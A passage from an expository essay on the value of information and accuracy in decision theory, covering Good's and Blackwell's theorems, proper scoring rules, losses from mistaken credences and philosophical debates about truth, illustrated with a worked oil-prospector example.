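| Positive | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Negative | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.69 |

When she sees the result she conditionalises, replacing her credences with her earlier credences conditional on that result. A positive result raises her credence in oil to 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77. This is well above one third, so she drills, with an expected utility of about 66.1. A negative result lowers her credence to 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09, and she walks away. Her expected utility before the test is 0.31 × 66.1 + 0.69 × 0, which is 20.5. We can get the same figure from the top row of the table,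 because she drills only after a positive result: 0.24 × 100 − 0.07 × 50 = 24 − 3.5 = 20.5.

If the surveyor charges a fee that lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount, the agent should be willing to pay up to 20.5 for the test. No test can be worth more to her than the 30 she would pay for certainty.

Information is worth nothing to her unless it might change what she does. A test that gives a positive result on 50% of plots with oil and 45% of plots without would be worth 0, because even a positive result would raise her credence only to 0.32, and she would still walk away. Even a good test is worth less to someone who has already run a similar one. If she runs the seismic test twice, with independent errors, and the first result is positive, she will drill even if the second is negative, because her credence will still be 0.43. The second run can change her choice only if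 the first was negative, so it adds only 1.65 (0.048 × 100 − 0.063 × 50) to the value of the first.

### The theorem and its proof

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before acting, and that she expects to gain if the result might change her choice. Savage had proved a version of this result in 1954.

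Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was responding to a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A man betting on a horse might work out its chances from the name of its jockey alone, or from everything he knows about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, each figure is correct relative to the evidence used to reach it. Ayer asked why the man should then prefer to base his bet on the second figure. Good answered that the man can expect to do better by using everything he knows.

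To see how the proof works, take each act and each result, and multiply the probability of the result by the expected utility of the act given that result. For the prospector and the seismic test, this gives:

| | Positive | Negative | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 24 − 3.5 = 20.5 | 6 − 31.5 = −25.5 | −5 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row totals are the expected utilities of the two acts without the test. If she decides now, she has to choose a whole row, and the best total is 0. If she waits for the result, she can choose the best entry in each column, for an expected utility of 20.5 + 0 = 20.5.

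In general, let f(A, e) be the entry for act A and result e:

f(A, e) = Σ P(s) · P(e | s) · u(A, s), summed over the states s

The theorem is then the inequality

Σₑ max_A f(A, e) ≥ max_A Σₑ f(A, e)

The left side is the expected utility of observing first, and the right side is the expected utility of deciding now. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let A* be the best act without the observation. Its row total is the right side of the inequality.
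2. In each column, the best entry is at least as large as the entry for A*, because A* is one of the acts she can choose from.
3. Adding up the columns, the sum of the best entries is at least as large as the row total for A*.

Each entry is already weighted by the probability of its result, so the inequality means that the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The two sides are equal only when one act is at least as good as every other whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise national income. If it chooses the best tax regime for each State separately, national income will be at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country.

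Ramsey had proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a two-page note that was first published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. His proof uses a curve that shows how much an agent can expect to get from her best act, given her credence p in some proposition. The prospector can expect the larger of 0 and 150p − 50, so her curve is flat up to a credence of one third and then rises in a straight line to 100.

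The seismic test will move her along this curve, either up to a credence of 0.77 (with probability 0.31) or down to 0.09 (with probability 0.69). The probability-weighted average of these is her current credence, 0.3. If we draw a straight line between the two points on the curve, its height at 0.3 is the expected utility of taking the test, 20.5. The curve's height at 0.3 is the expected utility of deciding without the test, 0. A curve like this is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line joining two of its points, so taking a free test never looks worse than deciding without one.

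Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust her actions by degrees and that her best action shifts smoothly with her credence. The curve then bends everywhere, so any observation that moves her credence has positive value. A prospector who could choose exactly how much to invest in the plot might gain even from the poor test, though it is useless to one who can only drill or walk away.

### What the proof assumes

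In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms spells out several assumptions that Good left implicit. The following list includes these and those that other writers have added.

1. The observation costs nothing. This rules out costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money. It also rules out cases in which knowing the answer makes an outcome worse, as when someone reads the plot of a crime novel in advance, an example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.
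2. The observation doesn't change the state. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.
3. The agent is sure that she will conditionalise on what she learns. She shouldn't look if she expects someone to tamper with her mind so that she believes the opposite of what she sees.
4. She maximises expected utility with precise credences, and is sure that she will still do so after the observation. Buchak's cautious agents sometimes refuse free information, and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem doesn't extend to agents whose credence in oil is, say, a range from 0.2 to 0.4.
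5. No other agent reacts to the observation. If the owner of the next plot sees the prospector running tests and raises his price, the theorem no longer applies.

In the proof, the first assumption lets us use the same utilities whether or not she looks, and the second lets us use the same probabilities for the states. The third and fourth ensure that she will choose the best entry in each column. The fifth keeps the table the same, since other people's behaviour can affect what each act leads to.

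Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and change by conditionalisation. Wheeler describes lore among them that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden disadvantage of learning itself. This is plausible for the crime novel, but less so for someone who expects to reason badly afterwards, because her loss comes from what she will do with the information, not from learning it.

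### When one test is better for everyone

The theorem compares having a test with having no test. The statistician David Blackwell used the idea of garbling to determine whether one test is better than another for everybody or only for some people. He used "experiment" for anything that, like the seismic test, gives each result with a fixed probability in each state.

Suppose a clerk copies the seismic results and reverses one in ten of them at random. The clerk's report is positive for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of plots with oil and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of plots without. It is a garbled version of the original result, because the clerk adds random errors without knowing anything more about the oil. The report is worth 22.2 − 6.3 = 15.9 to the prospector, compared with 20.5 for the original.

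According to Blackwell's theorem, one experiment gives every decision-maker at least as high an expected utility as a second, whatever her credences, available acts and utilities, if and only if the second is a garbled version of the first.

Half of this is easy to prove. Someone who has the original result can reverse it one time in ten herself and then act as she would have on the clerk's report, so she can do at least as well with the original.

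The harder half of the proof is to show that if experiment B is not a garbled version of experiment A, some agent would do better with B than with A. We can represent each garbling of A as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each result in each state. Choosing between two garblings at random is itself a garbling, so these points form a convex region, one without dents. B lies outside this region, so we can place a flat boundary between them. The slope of the boundary gives a weight to each pair of a state and a result of B.

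We now construct a decision problem with one act for each result of B, and set the utilities so that these weights determine the expected utility of any way of choosing an act. Someone who observes B can perform the act that matches its result. Someone who observes A must choose among the same acts using A's results, perhaps with some randomness, and every way of doing so is a garbling of A. All the garblings of A are on the opposite side of the boundary from B, so her expected utility is lower.

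Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the harder half for two states. Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* has a slightly stronger version, in which everyone has the same credences and available acts, and only their utilities differ.

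We can also compare experiments by how they change an agent's credences. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, a better experiment spreads her possible later credences further apart without changing their average. The seismic test moves the prospector's credence to 0.77 or 0.09, while the clerk's report moves it only to 0.64 or 0.12.

### Why most tests cannot be ranked

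Suppose a soil test never misses oil but gives a false alarm on 40% of plots without it. For the prospector it is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.28 × 50 = 16, so she prefers the seismic test. A second prospector has the same credences but a cheaper rig, so a dry hole has a utility of only −10 for her. Without a test she would drill, with an expected utility of 23. The seismic test raises this to 23.3 and the soil test to 27.2.

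| Value of the test | Seismic | Soil |
|---|---|---|
| A dry hole has a utility of −50 | 20.5 | 16 |
| A dry hole has a utility of −10 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

Neither test is a garbled version of the other. A positive seismic result is stronger evidence of oil, since it is eight times as likely on a plot with oil as on one without, while a positive soil result is only two and a half times as likely. But only a negative soil result rules out oil. Blackwell showed that when there are two states and each test has two results, one test is better for everyone only if both of its results are at least as strong as the other's. A test with fewer false alarms often misses more cases, so this condition often fails.

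With more than two states, the requirement is even stricter. Suppose a plot may have no oil, a little or a lot, and the prospector's credences in these are ¼, ½ and ¼. A drilling sample comes out positive with probability 0 if there is no oil, ½ if there is a little and 1 if there is a lot. A much weaker test, based on the smell of the soil, comes out positive with probabilities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 in the same three cases. Even so, the drilling sample is not better for everyone, because the soil test is not a garbling of it. In any garbling of the drilling sample, the middle probability would be exactly halfway between the other two, which here would be 0.505 rather than 0.50.

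Somebody must therefore prefer the smell test, such as someone deciding whether to bet, at even odds, that there is a little oil. Whatever the drilling sample shows, her credence in "a little" stays at ½, because a positive result rules out "none" and makes "a lot" more likely by the same amount, and a negative result does the reverse. The smell test moves her credence only to 0.4975 or 0.5025, but that is enough to make one side of the bet slightly better.

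Blackwell's ordering is demanding because a single unusual decision problem can prevent it from ranking two experiments. Chen (2025) proposes two weaker orderings in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* that rank more pairs of experiments, and applies them to choices between two acts. An agent who knows which decision she faces doesn't need an ordering, since she can calculate what each experiment is worth to her.

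### Learning without certainty

In Good's proof, an observation makes the agent certain of something, such as that the test was positive, but people often learn something without gaining such certainty. If the prospector glances at a rock core at dusk to see whether it is stained, her credence that it is stained might rise to 0.8 without her becoming certain of any statement.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The glance changes her credence that the core is stained, but it doesn't change her credence in oil given that the core is stained, or given that it isn't. Suppose these conditional credences are 0.6 and 0.1. If her credence in a stain rises to 0.8, her new credence in oil is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

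Paul Graves proved that Good's theorem also holds for agents who learn by Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms sketches the argument. Although the prospector can't describe what she will see, she can describe the credences she might end up with. She can therefore treat "my credence in a stain will be 0.8" like an experimental result. If she trusts the glance, her current credence in a stain, conditional on her later credence being 0.8, is also 0.8. She is then in the same position as someone who learns a definite result and conditionalises on it, so the original proof applies.

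Suppose her credence that the core is stained is now 0.4, and she expects the glance to raise it to 0.8 with probability 1/3 or lower it to 0.2 with probability 2/3. Her credence in oil will then be 0.5 or 0.2, and she will drill only in the first case, with an expected utility of 25. The glance is therefore worth 25/3, or about 8.3. A good look in daylight would settle whether the core is stained, so it would be worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.

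Skyrms showed that the theorem doesn't need Jeffrey's rule either. The agent only needs to trust her later credences in the way just described, a requirement he calls condition M. Her present credence is then the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is. Ramsey's curve is convex, so its average height over her later credences is at least its height at her present one. This argument doesn't depend on how her credences change. She might make an observation she could not have described in advance, or think harder about what she already knows.

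Before he hears the sirens, Ulysses violates condition M. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but even supposing that he will come to believe this, he still thinks they are dangerous. He therefore has good reason to avoid hearing the song, and to have himself tied up in case he does. Skyrms also points out that an agent who violates condition M can be led to accept a series of bets, some now and some later, on which she is certain to lose overall.

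He also extended the theorem to cases where an act and a state determine only the chances of the outcomes. For example, a rig might break down even on a plot with oil. Observing first is still at least as good in expectation, provided that the result does not change the utilities of the outcomes or their chances given the act and the state. But the theorem fails in Jeffrey's own decision theory, which counts an act as evidence about the state even when the act has no effect on it.

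Applying Good's theorem over and over would also be a mistake. If another free observation is always available and there is no deadline, an agent who always observes before acting will never act. The theorem compares acting now with acting after an observation, so it doesn't imply that she should put off acting forever.

### Evidence that misleads

The prospector expects to gain from the seismic test, but she may lose by it. With probability 0.07, there is no oil but the test is positive. She then drills a dry hole and gets −50, when without the test she would have walked away with 0. She learned something true, that the test was positive, and responded to it correctly, but the evidence was misleading. With probability 0.06, there is oil but the test is negative. This evidence is also misleading, but she is no worse off than without the test, because she would have walked away anyway.

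The value of 20.5 already accounts for the risk of a dry hole. Ahmed and Salow note that the theorem guarantees only that looking is better in expectation, given the agent's credences beforehand, not that she will do better by looking.

Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, saw this distinction in 1931, over thirty years before Good's note. According to Torsell, she gave two arguments about someone who makes a long series of bets. The first shows that the bettor will actually win at least as much with more evidence, but it assumes that her probabilities equal the actual frequencies. The second drops this assumption and concerns only the gains she expects.

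If thirty of the prospector's hundred plots have oil and the test performs as she expects, it will be positive on 24 plots with oil and 7 without. Drilling those earns her 24 × 100 − 7 × 50 = 2,050, compared with nothing if she has no test. But if only five plots have oil, the same test is positive on average on 4 plots with oil and 9.5 without. Fewer than a third of the positive plots have oil, so they aren't worth drilling. She drills them anyway, because she began with a credence of 0.3, and loses 75 on average, when without the test she would have lost nothing.

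An agent with inaccurate credences can also undervalue information. The prospector on solid granite, whose credence in oil is 0.99, has an expected utility of 98.5 if he drills at once. Learning for certain whether there was oil would raise his expected utility to 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the truth is worth only 0.5 to him. The seismic test is worth nothing to him, since even a negative result would leave his credence at about 0.96 and he would still drill. If a surveyor offered to tell him the truth for a fee of 1, he would be right, by his own credences, to refuse, even though the answer would have saved him a loss of 50.

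## What does a mistaken belief cost?

The prospector on granite loses 50 because he is nearly certain of oil that isn't there, while a passer-by with the same false belief but no drilling rights loses nothing. If an agent's mistake affects her goals only through what she chooses, how much it sets her back depends on the options she has.

### When an error changes the choice

Suppose that 30% of plots like the first prospector's have oil, so the real chance of oil is 0.3. At that chance, drilling is worth −5 and walking away is worth 0. But she acts on her credence, and drills if it is above one third. Her expected loss is how much worse she does, on average, than someone who acts on the real chance.

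| Her credence in oil | What she does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Walks away | 0 |
| 0.2 | Walks away | 0 |
| 0.34 | Drills | 5 |
| 0.4 | Drills | 5 |
| 0.99 | Drills | 5 |

In a single decision, the more accurate of two people can do worse. A credence of 0.1 is five times as far from the real chance as a credence of 0.34, but the agent loses nothing by acting on 0.1 and loses 5 by acting on 0.34.

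When an error does change her choice, she loses 150 times the difference between the real chance and one third. If the real chance were 0.9 and her credence were 0.3, she would decline a gamble worth 85. An error changes her choice only if one third lies between her credence and the real chance, so she never loses more than 150 times the size of the error, or 1.5 for an error of 0.01.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, shows how to find the credence threshold for any choice between two acts that depends on one proposition. In his example, Alice decides whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she gets −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, she gets −2 with it and 0 without it. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so that loss doesn't affect her choice. Leaving the umbrella at home makes her 3 worse off if it rains, and taking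 it makes her 2 worse off if it stays dry. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4.

Levinstein calls the sum of the two avoidable losses, here 5, the stakes of the decision. For the prospector, drilling a dry plot costs 50 and walking away from oil costs 100, so her threshold is 50/150 and her stakes are 150. A choice among more acts can have more thresholds, and so more points at which an error changes what the agent chooses. If the prospector can choose exactly how much to invest in the plot, almost any error costs her something.

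### Averaging over many decisions

People often form beliefs before they know what they will use them for. The prospector's credence in oil might also affect what she bids for the next plot, how much insurance she buys and whether she lends money to a neighbour who is drilling. Each of these choices has its own threshold.

Suppose someone offers an agent a ticket that pays 1 if there is oil. The price t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If her credence that there is oil is q, she buys whenever t is below q. If the real chance of oil is p, the ticket is worth p on average, so she should buy whenever t is below p.

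If q is higher than p, she goes wrong only when the price is between the two, where she buys a ticket for t − p more than it is worth. Her average loss is therefore

∫ (t − p) dt, from t = p to t = q, which equals (q − p)²/2.

If q is lower than p, she passes up good tickets priced between q and p, and the average loss is the same. The error is squared because a larger error affects more prices and makes the worst mistakes more expensive. Doubling the error quadruples the average loss. When the real chance is 0.3, a credence of 0.4 costs her 0.005 a ticket, 0.5 costs 0.02, and 0.99 costs about 0.24. Credences of 0.4 and 0.99 led to the same decision about whether to drill, but they produce different average losses over a varied set of choices.

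On any particular plot, the oil is either there or not. We can compare her with someone who knows which by setting p at 1 or 0. She then loses (1 − q)²/2 on average if there is oil and q²/2 if there isn't. Doubling these gives the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. If we weight the two losses by the real chance of oil, we get

p(1 − q)²/2 + (1 − p)q²/2 = (q − p)²/2 + p(1 − p)/2

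The last term is the loss from not knowing whether there is oil. When the chance of oil is 0.3, this loss is 0.105, even for someone whose credence is exactly 0.3. The other term is the extra loss from being wrong about the chance.

An agent can use the same formula to judge her own credence by putting it in place of p. She then expects the lowest loss from acting on the credence she has. Statisticians call a measure of inaccuracy with this feature a proper scoring rule.

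Some natural measures aren't proper. Suppose we score a credence by its plain distance from the truth, which is 1 if there is oil and 0 if there isn't. Someone whose credence is 0.3 expects a distance of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if they report it, but only 0.3 if they report 0. Levinstein gives a stranger case, in which a ball is drawn from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Credences of one third in each colour have a total distance from the truth of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while credences of 0 in all three have a total distance of only 1, even though one of the colours has to come up.

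### Schervish's theorem

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that the connection between scoring rules and decisions is general. In Levinstein's version of the theorem, the agent gives each threshold t a weight m(t), which combines how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold and how high she expects the stakes to be. Let her credence in a proposition be x. If the proposition is true, she makes a mistake in every decision whose threshold is above x, and each mistake costs 1 − t per unit of stakes. If it is false, she makes a mistake in every decision whose threshold is below x, and each costs t. Her average losses are therefore

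g₁(x) = ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, from t = x to t = 1, if the proposition is true

g₀(x) = ∫ t m(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = x, if it is false

The theorem is that these two losses always form a proper scoring rule. If she gives some weight to practically every threshold, the rule is strictly proper, which means she expects every other credence to do worse than her own. Apart from some degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule comes from some set of weights.

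The rule is proper because, in each decision, an agent who maximises expected utility expects to do at least as well by acting on her own credence as by acting on any other. She must therefore expect the same on average. Acting on a different credence would lead her to choose what she considers the worse act in any decision whose threshold lies between that credence and hers. If she thinks such decisions might come up, she expects the other credence to do worse overall.

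The decisions an agent expects to face therefore determine which scoring rule is right for her. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score. Giving much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 gives the logarithmic score, on which the penalty for a credence x in a truth is −ln x. Giving more weight to thresholds near ½ gives Levinstein's spherical score.

He illustrates the difference with the chance that his house will burn down next year. Someone with a credence of 0.01 should pay a lot more for insurance than someone with a credence of 0.0001. If the house burns down, the Brier score is nearly the same for both (0.9801 and 0.9998), but the logarithmic score is about 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. No standard rule fits perfectly, because the logarithmic score also separates a credence of one in a million from one in ten million, and he would act the same on either.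 For rain, most of his decisions depend on whether it is more likely than not, so the spherical score fits better.

The choice of scoring rule also affects what an agent should find out. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her baseball team has won. She can learn who pitched, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. If the Brier score suits her decisions, she should find out who pitched, since the expected penalty is 0.1875 rather than 0.2. If the logarithmic score suits them, she should take the chance of learning the result, since the expected penalty is 0.55 rather than 0.56.

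### What accuracy guarantees

If two credences in a proposition are both too high, or both too low, the one nearer the real chance never leads to a worse choice in a decision that depends on that proposition alone. If one is too high and the other too low, the less accurate one can lead to the better choice, as the credence of 0.1 did. Averaging over varied decisions removes much of the effect of luck. If all thresholds have equal weight, the credence nearer the chance always has the lower average loss.

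We can also compare credences with the truth. If there is oil, every credence below 1 is too low. A person with a credence of 0.6 then does at least as well as one with a credence of 0.5 in every decision that depends only on whether there is oil.

An agent with more accurate beliefs overall may still do worse, because she may be accurate about things that matter little to her decisions. Levinstein remarks that we are much more likely to have to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. He adds up the scores for different propositions, but gives more weight to those the agent expects to act on. These weights are her own estimates, so if she misjudges which decisions she will face, she may work hard on beliefs she never uses.

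Like Good's theorem on free information, these results assume an agent with precise credences who maximises expected utility. They also assume that neither her act nor her credence affects whether the proposition is true, and that she doesn't value having the credence for its own sake. Levinstein sets aside, for example, the pleasure of being confident that your colleagues like you.

### Errors that build up

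An agent can lose much more if she acts on the same mistake over and over. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much. Their agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, forever, and values each step's utility at γ times that of the step before. The most it can get is therefore 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. Its beliefs have an error of ε if, whatever has happened and whatever it does, the probability it gives to any event at the next step is off by at most ε. An agent that maximises expected utility by such beliefs falls short of the best possible total by at most

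2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The proof first bounds the error in the agent's forecast. After n steps, the probability the agent gives to any course of events is off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so its estimate of the utility it will get at that point is off by at most the same amount. Adding up the discounted errors shows that the agent can misjudge the value of any one policy by at most half of the bound above. The full bound is twice this because the agent may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one.

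If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.001, the bound is about 18 out of a possible 100. If ε is 0.01, the bound is over 99, so the agent could in principle lose almost everything.

The worst case that Tětek and colleagues construct is like a machine that produces a utility of 1 a day until it breaks. Its owner can run it carefully, which never breaks it, or carelessly, which breaks it with a probability of 2% a day. She believes that both ways carry a 1% daily risk. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, but because she sees no difference between the two ways, she may run the machine carelessly every day. She then gets about a third of the utility she could have had. If her errors are ten times smaller, so that the careless way carries a 0.2% risk and she puts both risks at 0.1%, she loses about 16 of the possible 100 units of utility, which is close to the bound.

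Random errors don't always cancel out, because a maximiser picks whatever looks best to it and so tends to pick the acts it has overrated. Tětek and colleagues also describe an environment in which errors of a fixed size, each equally likely to be upward or downward, cause an average loss of at least a sixteenth of the bound.

These are worst cases, and they arise only when the error changes the choice. If the machine's owner had thought that running it carelessly was even slightly riskier than running it carefully, she would have run it carefully and lost nothing.

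Tětek and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that can rewrite their own policies. They found that this ability doesn't make inaccurate beliefs more harmful, because an agent that always picks the best act by its own beliefs won't adopt a policy that looks worse to it. But if an agent sometimes picks slightly inferior acts, one of them may be to adopt a worse policy. In the worst case, its losses at later steps then grow exponentially until it gets nothing.

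### Is accuracy only a guide to action?

Philosophers disagree about whether this practical benefit is the reason accuracy matters. James Joyce argues from accuracy alone that credences should obey the laws of probability, but his argument requires proper measures of inaccuracy. In 2007, Allan Gibbard doubted that a pure concern for truth could explain the restriction to proper measures. Someone who wants her credences to be as high as possible in truths and as low as possible in falsehoods might well measure inaccuracy by plain distance. She would then think her credence of 0.3 in oil should be 0.

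Gibbard's explanation was that credences have guidance value, the value we can expect from letting them guide our choices across the decisions we might face. Schervish's theorem shows why an agent who cares about guidance value will want to keep her credence of 0.3. Konek notes in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that some philosophers defend coherence similarly, arguing that incoherent credences are needlessly bad at guiding action.

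Joyce gave the best reply in 2009, arguing that we can rule out improper measures without mentioning action. For any coherent set of credences, an agent might have evidence, such as knowledge of the real chances, that makes those credences the right ones to have. If a measure of inaccuracy put some other credences closer to the truth however things turned out, it would imply that she was wrong to follow her evidence. Plain distance has this implication in the urn case. The reply is plausible, but it relies on a view about which credences are rational and not only on a concern for truth, so it doesn't fully answer Gibbard. An agent who cares only about wells and dry holes doesn't need to settle the matter, because guidance value gives her a reason to want accurate credences either way.

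The two approaches differ more clearly over outright belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a theory that assigns a value of R to believing a truth, −W to believing a falsehood, and 0 to suspending judgement. On this theory, you should believe a proposition if your credence in it is above W/(R + W). This is the same formula the prospector used, and R = 100 and W = 50 give her threshold of one third. But a prospector with a credence of 0.4 can sensibly drill while believing that the plot is probably dry, so the threshold for acting on a proposition isn't a good threshold for believing it.

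### Would something other than truth serve us better?

Stephen Stich made a more radical challenge in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He thinks of beliefs as brain states, which are true or false only under an interpretation that matches them with propositions. Our intuitions favour one interpretation, but there are countless others, and each defines its own truth-like property. Stich asks why we should want our beliefs to be true rather than to have one of these other properties.

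In his example, Harry's plane leaves at 7:45 and will crash. If Harry correctly believes that it leaves at 7:45, he catches it and dies. If he wrongly believes that it leaves at 8:45, he misses it and lives. An alternative interpretation swaps these two beliefs and leaves all the others alone. The belief that saves Harry counts as "true" on this interpretation, so "true" beliefs in the new sense seem to serve him slightly better than true ones.

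In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, a reply to his critics, Stich (1991) imagines a genie who offers to alter our minds so that we form more true beliefs. Before accepting, Stich would want to know whether the change would bring about what he values. Expected utility theory applies the same standard to any other choice.

William Lycan gave the strongest answer to the challenge. He argued that natural selection could not have produced minds that reliably form the most useful beliefs instead of true ones, because people's lives vary too much and too unpredictably. Anyone who tries to improve Harry's beliefs faces the same problem. A false belief about the departure time helps him on one day, but makes him miss every other 7:45 flight. To know when to give him that belief, someone would have to know which planes will crash, and could then tell Harry instead. His decision depends on both the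 departure time and whether the flight is safe, and he dies because he is wrong about the flight's safety.

Stich agreed with Lycan about what selection could not do, but he doubted that it had made our ways of forming beliefs especially good at finding the truth. He called this an empirical question on which neither of them had much evidence. He also pointed out that a very different kind of mind might work extremely well even if our interpretation assigned no meaning to its internal states, so that none of them would be true or false. This point is harder to answer, but we can calculate the loss from an error using only an agent's choices and the real chances, so we could measure how well such a mind guided action without calling its states beliefs.

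### Does truth cause success?

Wrenn (2010), in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, thinks Stich's argument fails, because a moped is still useful even if there are better ways to get to work. But he uses Stich's truth-like properties to argue that truth isn't useful as a means at all.

Wrenn criticises a common argument that true beliefs are useful. According to this argument, if you believe correctly that doing A will achieve E, and you do A, then you achieve E. Other true beliefs are useful because we infer beliefs of this kind from them. Wrenn objects that acting on a true belief doesn't guarantee success. Suppose you believe correctly that aspirin will cure your headache, but a prankster has filled the aspirin bottle with sugar pills. If you take one, you act on a true belief and still have a headache. In other cases, people act on false beliefs and get what they want by luck.

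He calls a belief about how to reach a goal "helpful" if acting on it would in fact achieve that goal. Many helpful beliefs are true, but some are false. If a belief is helpful, you will succeed by acting on it whether or not it is also true:

P(success | helpful and true) = P(success | helpful) = 1

Philosophers say that in such a case helpfulness screens off truth from success. Wrenn compares truth to the colour of a hammer. If one company makes sturdy blue hammers and another makes fragile yellow ones, the blue hammers drive nails better because they are sturdy, not because they are blue. He concludes that truth, like blueness, is at most a sign of something useful.

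This argument would also prove that sturdiness is useless, yet sturdiness is Wrenn's own example of a useful property. Suppose we call a hammer "effective" if swinging it would drive in the nail. Once we know that a hammer is effective, learning that it is sturdy doesn't make success any more likely, so effectiveness screens off sturdiness. But sturdiness still contributes to success, because it is part of what makes the hammer effective. In the same way, a belief is often helpful because it is true, so its truth can contribute to success even if helpfulness screens it off.

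Wrenn anticipates the complaint that helpfulness is an artificial property. He replies that truth is no more natural, because the relations between our beliefs and the world are just as much of a jumble. Even if he is right, this doesn't answer the objection about the hammer, that he has defined helpfulness by the success it is supposed to explain.

Even if Wrenn were right, it would hardly change what an agent should do. He accepts that we may benefit from pursuing truth, just as a shopper who can't tell whether a hammer is sturdy has good reason to pick a blue one if blue hammers tend to be sturdy. The prospector can drill a sample to find out whether there is oil, but she has no separate test for whether a belief will help with decisions she hasn't faced yet.

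## When can free information be bad for an agent acting alone?

Good's theorem implies that the prospector should take any free test before deciding whether to drill. The theorem assumes that the test is free, that taking it doesn't affect what she finds, and that she will make good use of the result. Each assumption can fail even when no other agent reacts to what she does.

### Time, attention and thought

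Suppose each run of the seismic test takes a day, and each day of delay costs her 3. The first run is worth 20.5, so she does it, and the result is positive. A second run by itself would be worthless, because she would still drill if it were negative. But if she plans to do a third run whenever the second is negative, two negative results would lower her credence to 0.14 and she would not drill. This plan is worth about 6 and costs about 4 on average, because she often stops after the second run. An agent who considers only whether the next test could change her decision may therefore stop testing too early.

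An agent can value thinking in the same way. Before she does a calculation, the prospector can treat its result as something she is about to observe. The value of another step of thought is how much she expects it to improve her choice, minus the value of the time it takes. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this idea in 1991 to design programs that decide which calculations to do next. Working out the best plan for thinking also takes thought, so at some point an agent has to rely on a rule of thumb.

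Free information also takes effort to attend to. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory of rational inattention, in which agents choose how closely to look. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a credence p in oil is −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). A common version deducts from the agent's payoff an amount proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. The prospector's credence of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61. If the deduction is 50 per unit, it would be 30.5 for certainty, slightly more than the 30 that certainty is worth. Her best plan is still to look, but only closely enough to end up with a credence of 0.67 or 0.09, which is worth about 18 before a deduction of about 9.

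Resource-rational analysis, a term associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, applies this reasoning to whole methods of thinking. The best method is the one, among those a limited mind could use, that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes. If the prospector needs ten days to find out for certain whether there is oil, the delay costs her all of the 30 she gains. A single run of the seismic test is sometimes wrong, but it leaves her 17.5 better off.

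Expected utility theory has trouble describing an agent who skips thinking that isn't worth the effort. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. She wins 10 if she names the digit correctly, so a guess is worth 1 to her and computing the digit would gain her 9. If the effort of computing it is as bad for her as losing 20, she should guess. But this calculation assumes she has a credence of 0.1 in each digit, and the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth. Savage suspected that including the effort of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

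Even so, these losses mean that the information was not really free, and once we subtract them from the outcomes, the theorem still holds for what remains. We can identify such a loss by asking whether the agent would be worse off after looking even if she then made the choice she would have made anyway. The prospector loses the day whatever she does with the result, and someone who learns the ending of a crime novel loses the suspense even if she still reads it. In most of the cases below, the agent would lose nothing by looking if she then chose as before, but she does worse because she will choose differently.

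### When looking is itself evidence

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a choice between a black box and a white box. Before choosing, you may look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor filled the boxes according to whether she expected you to look. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

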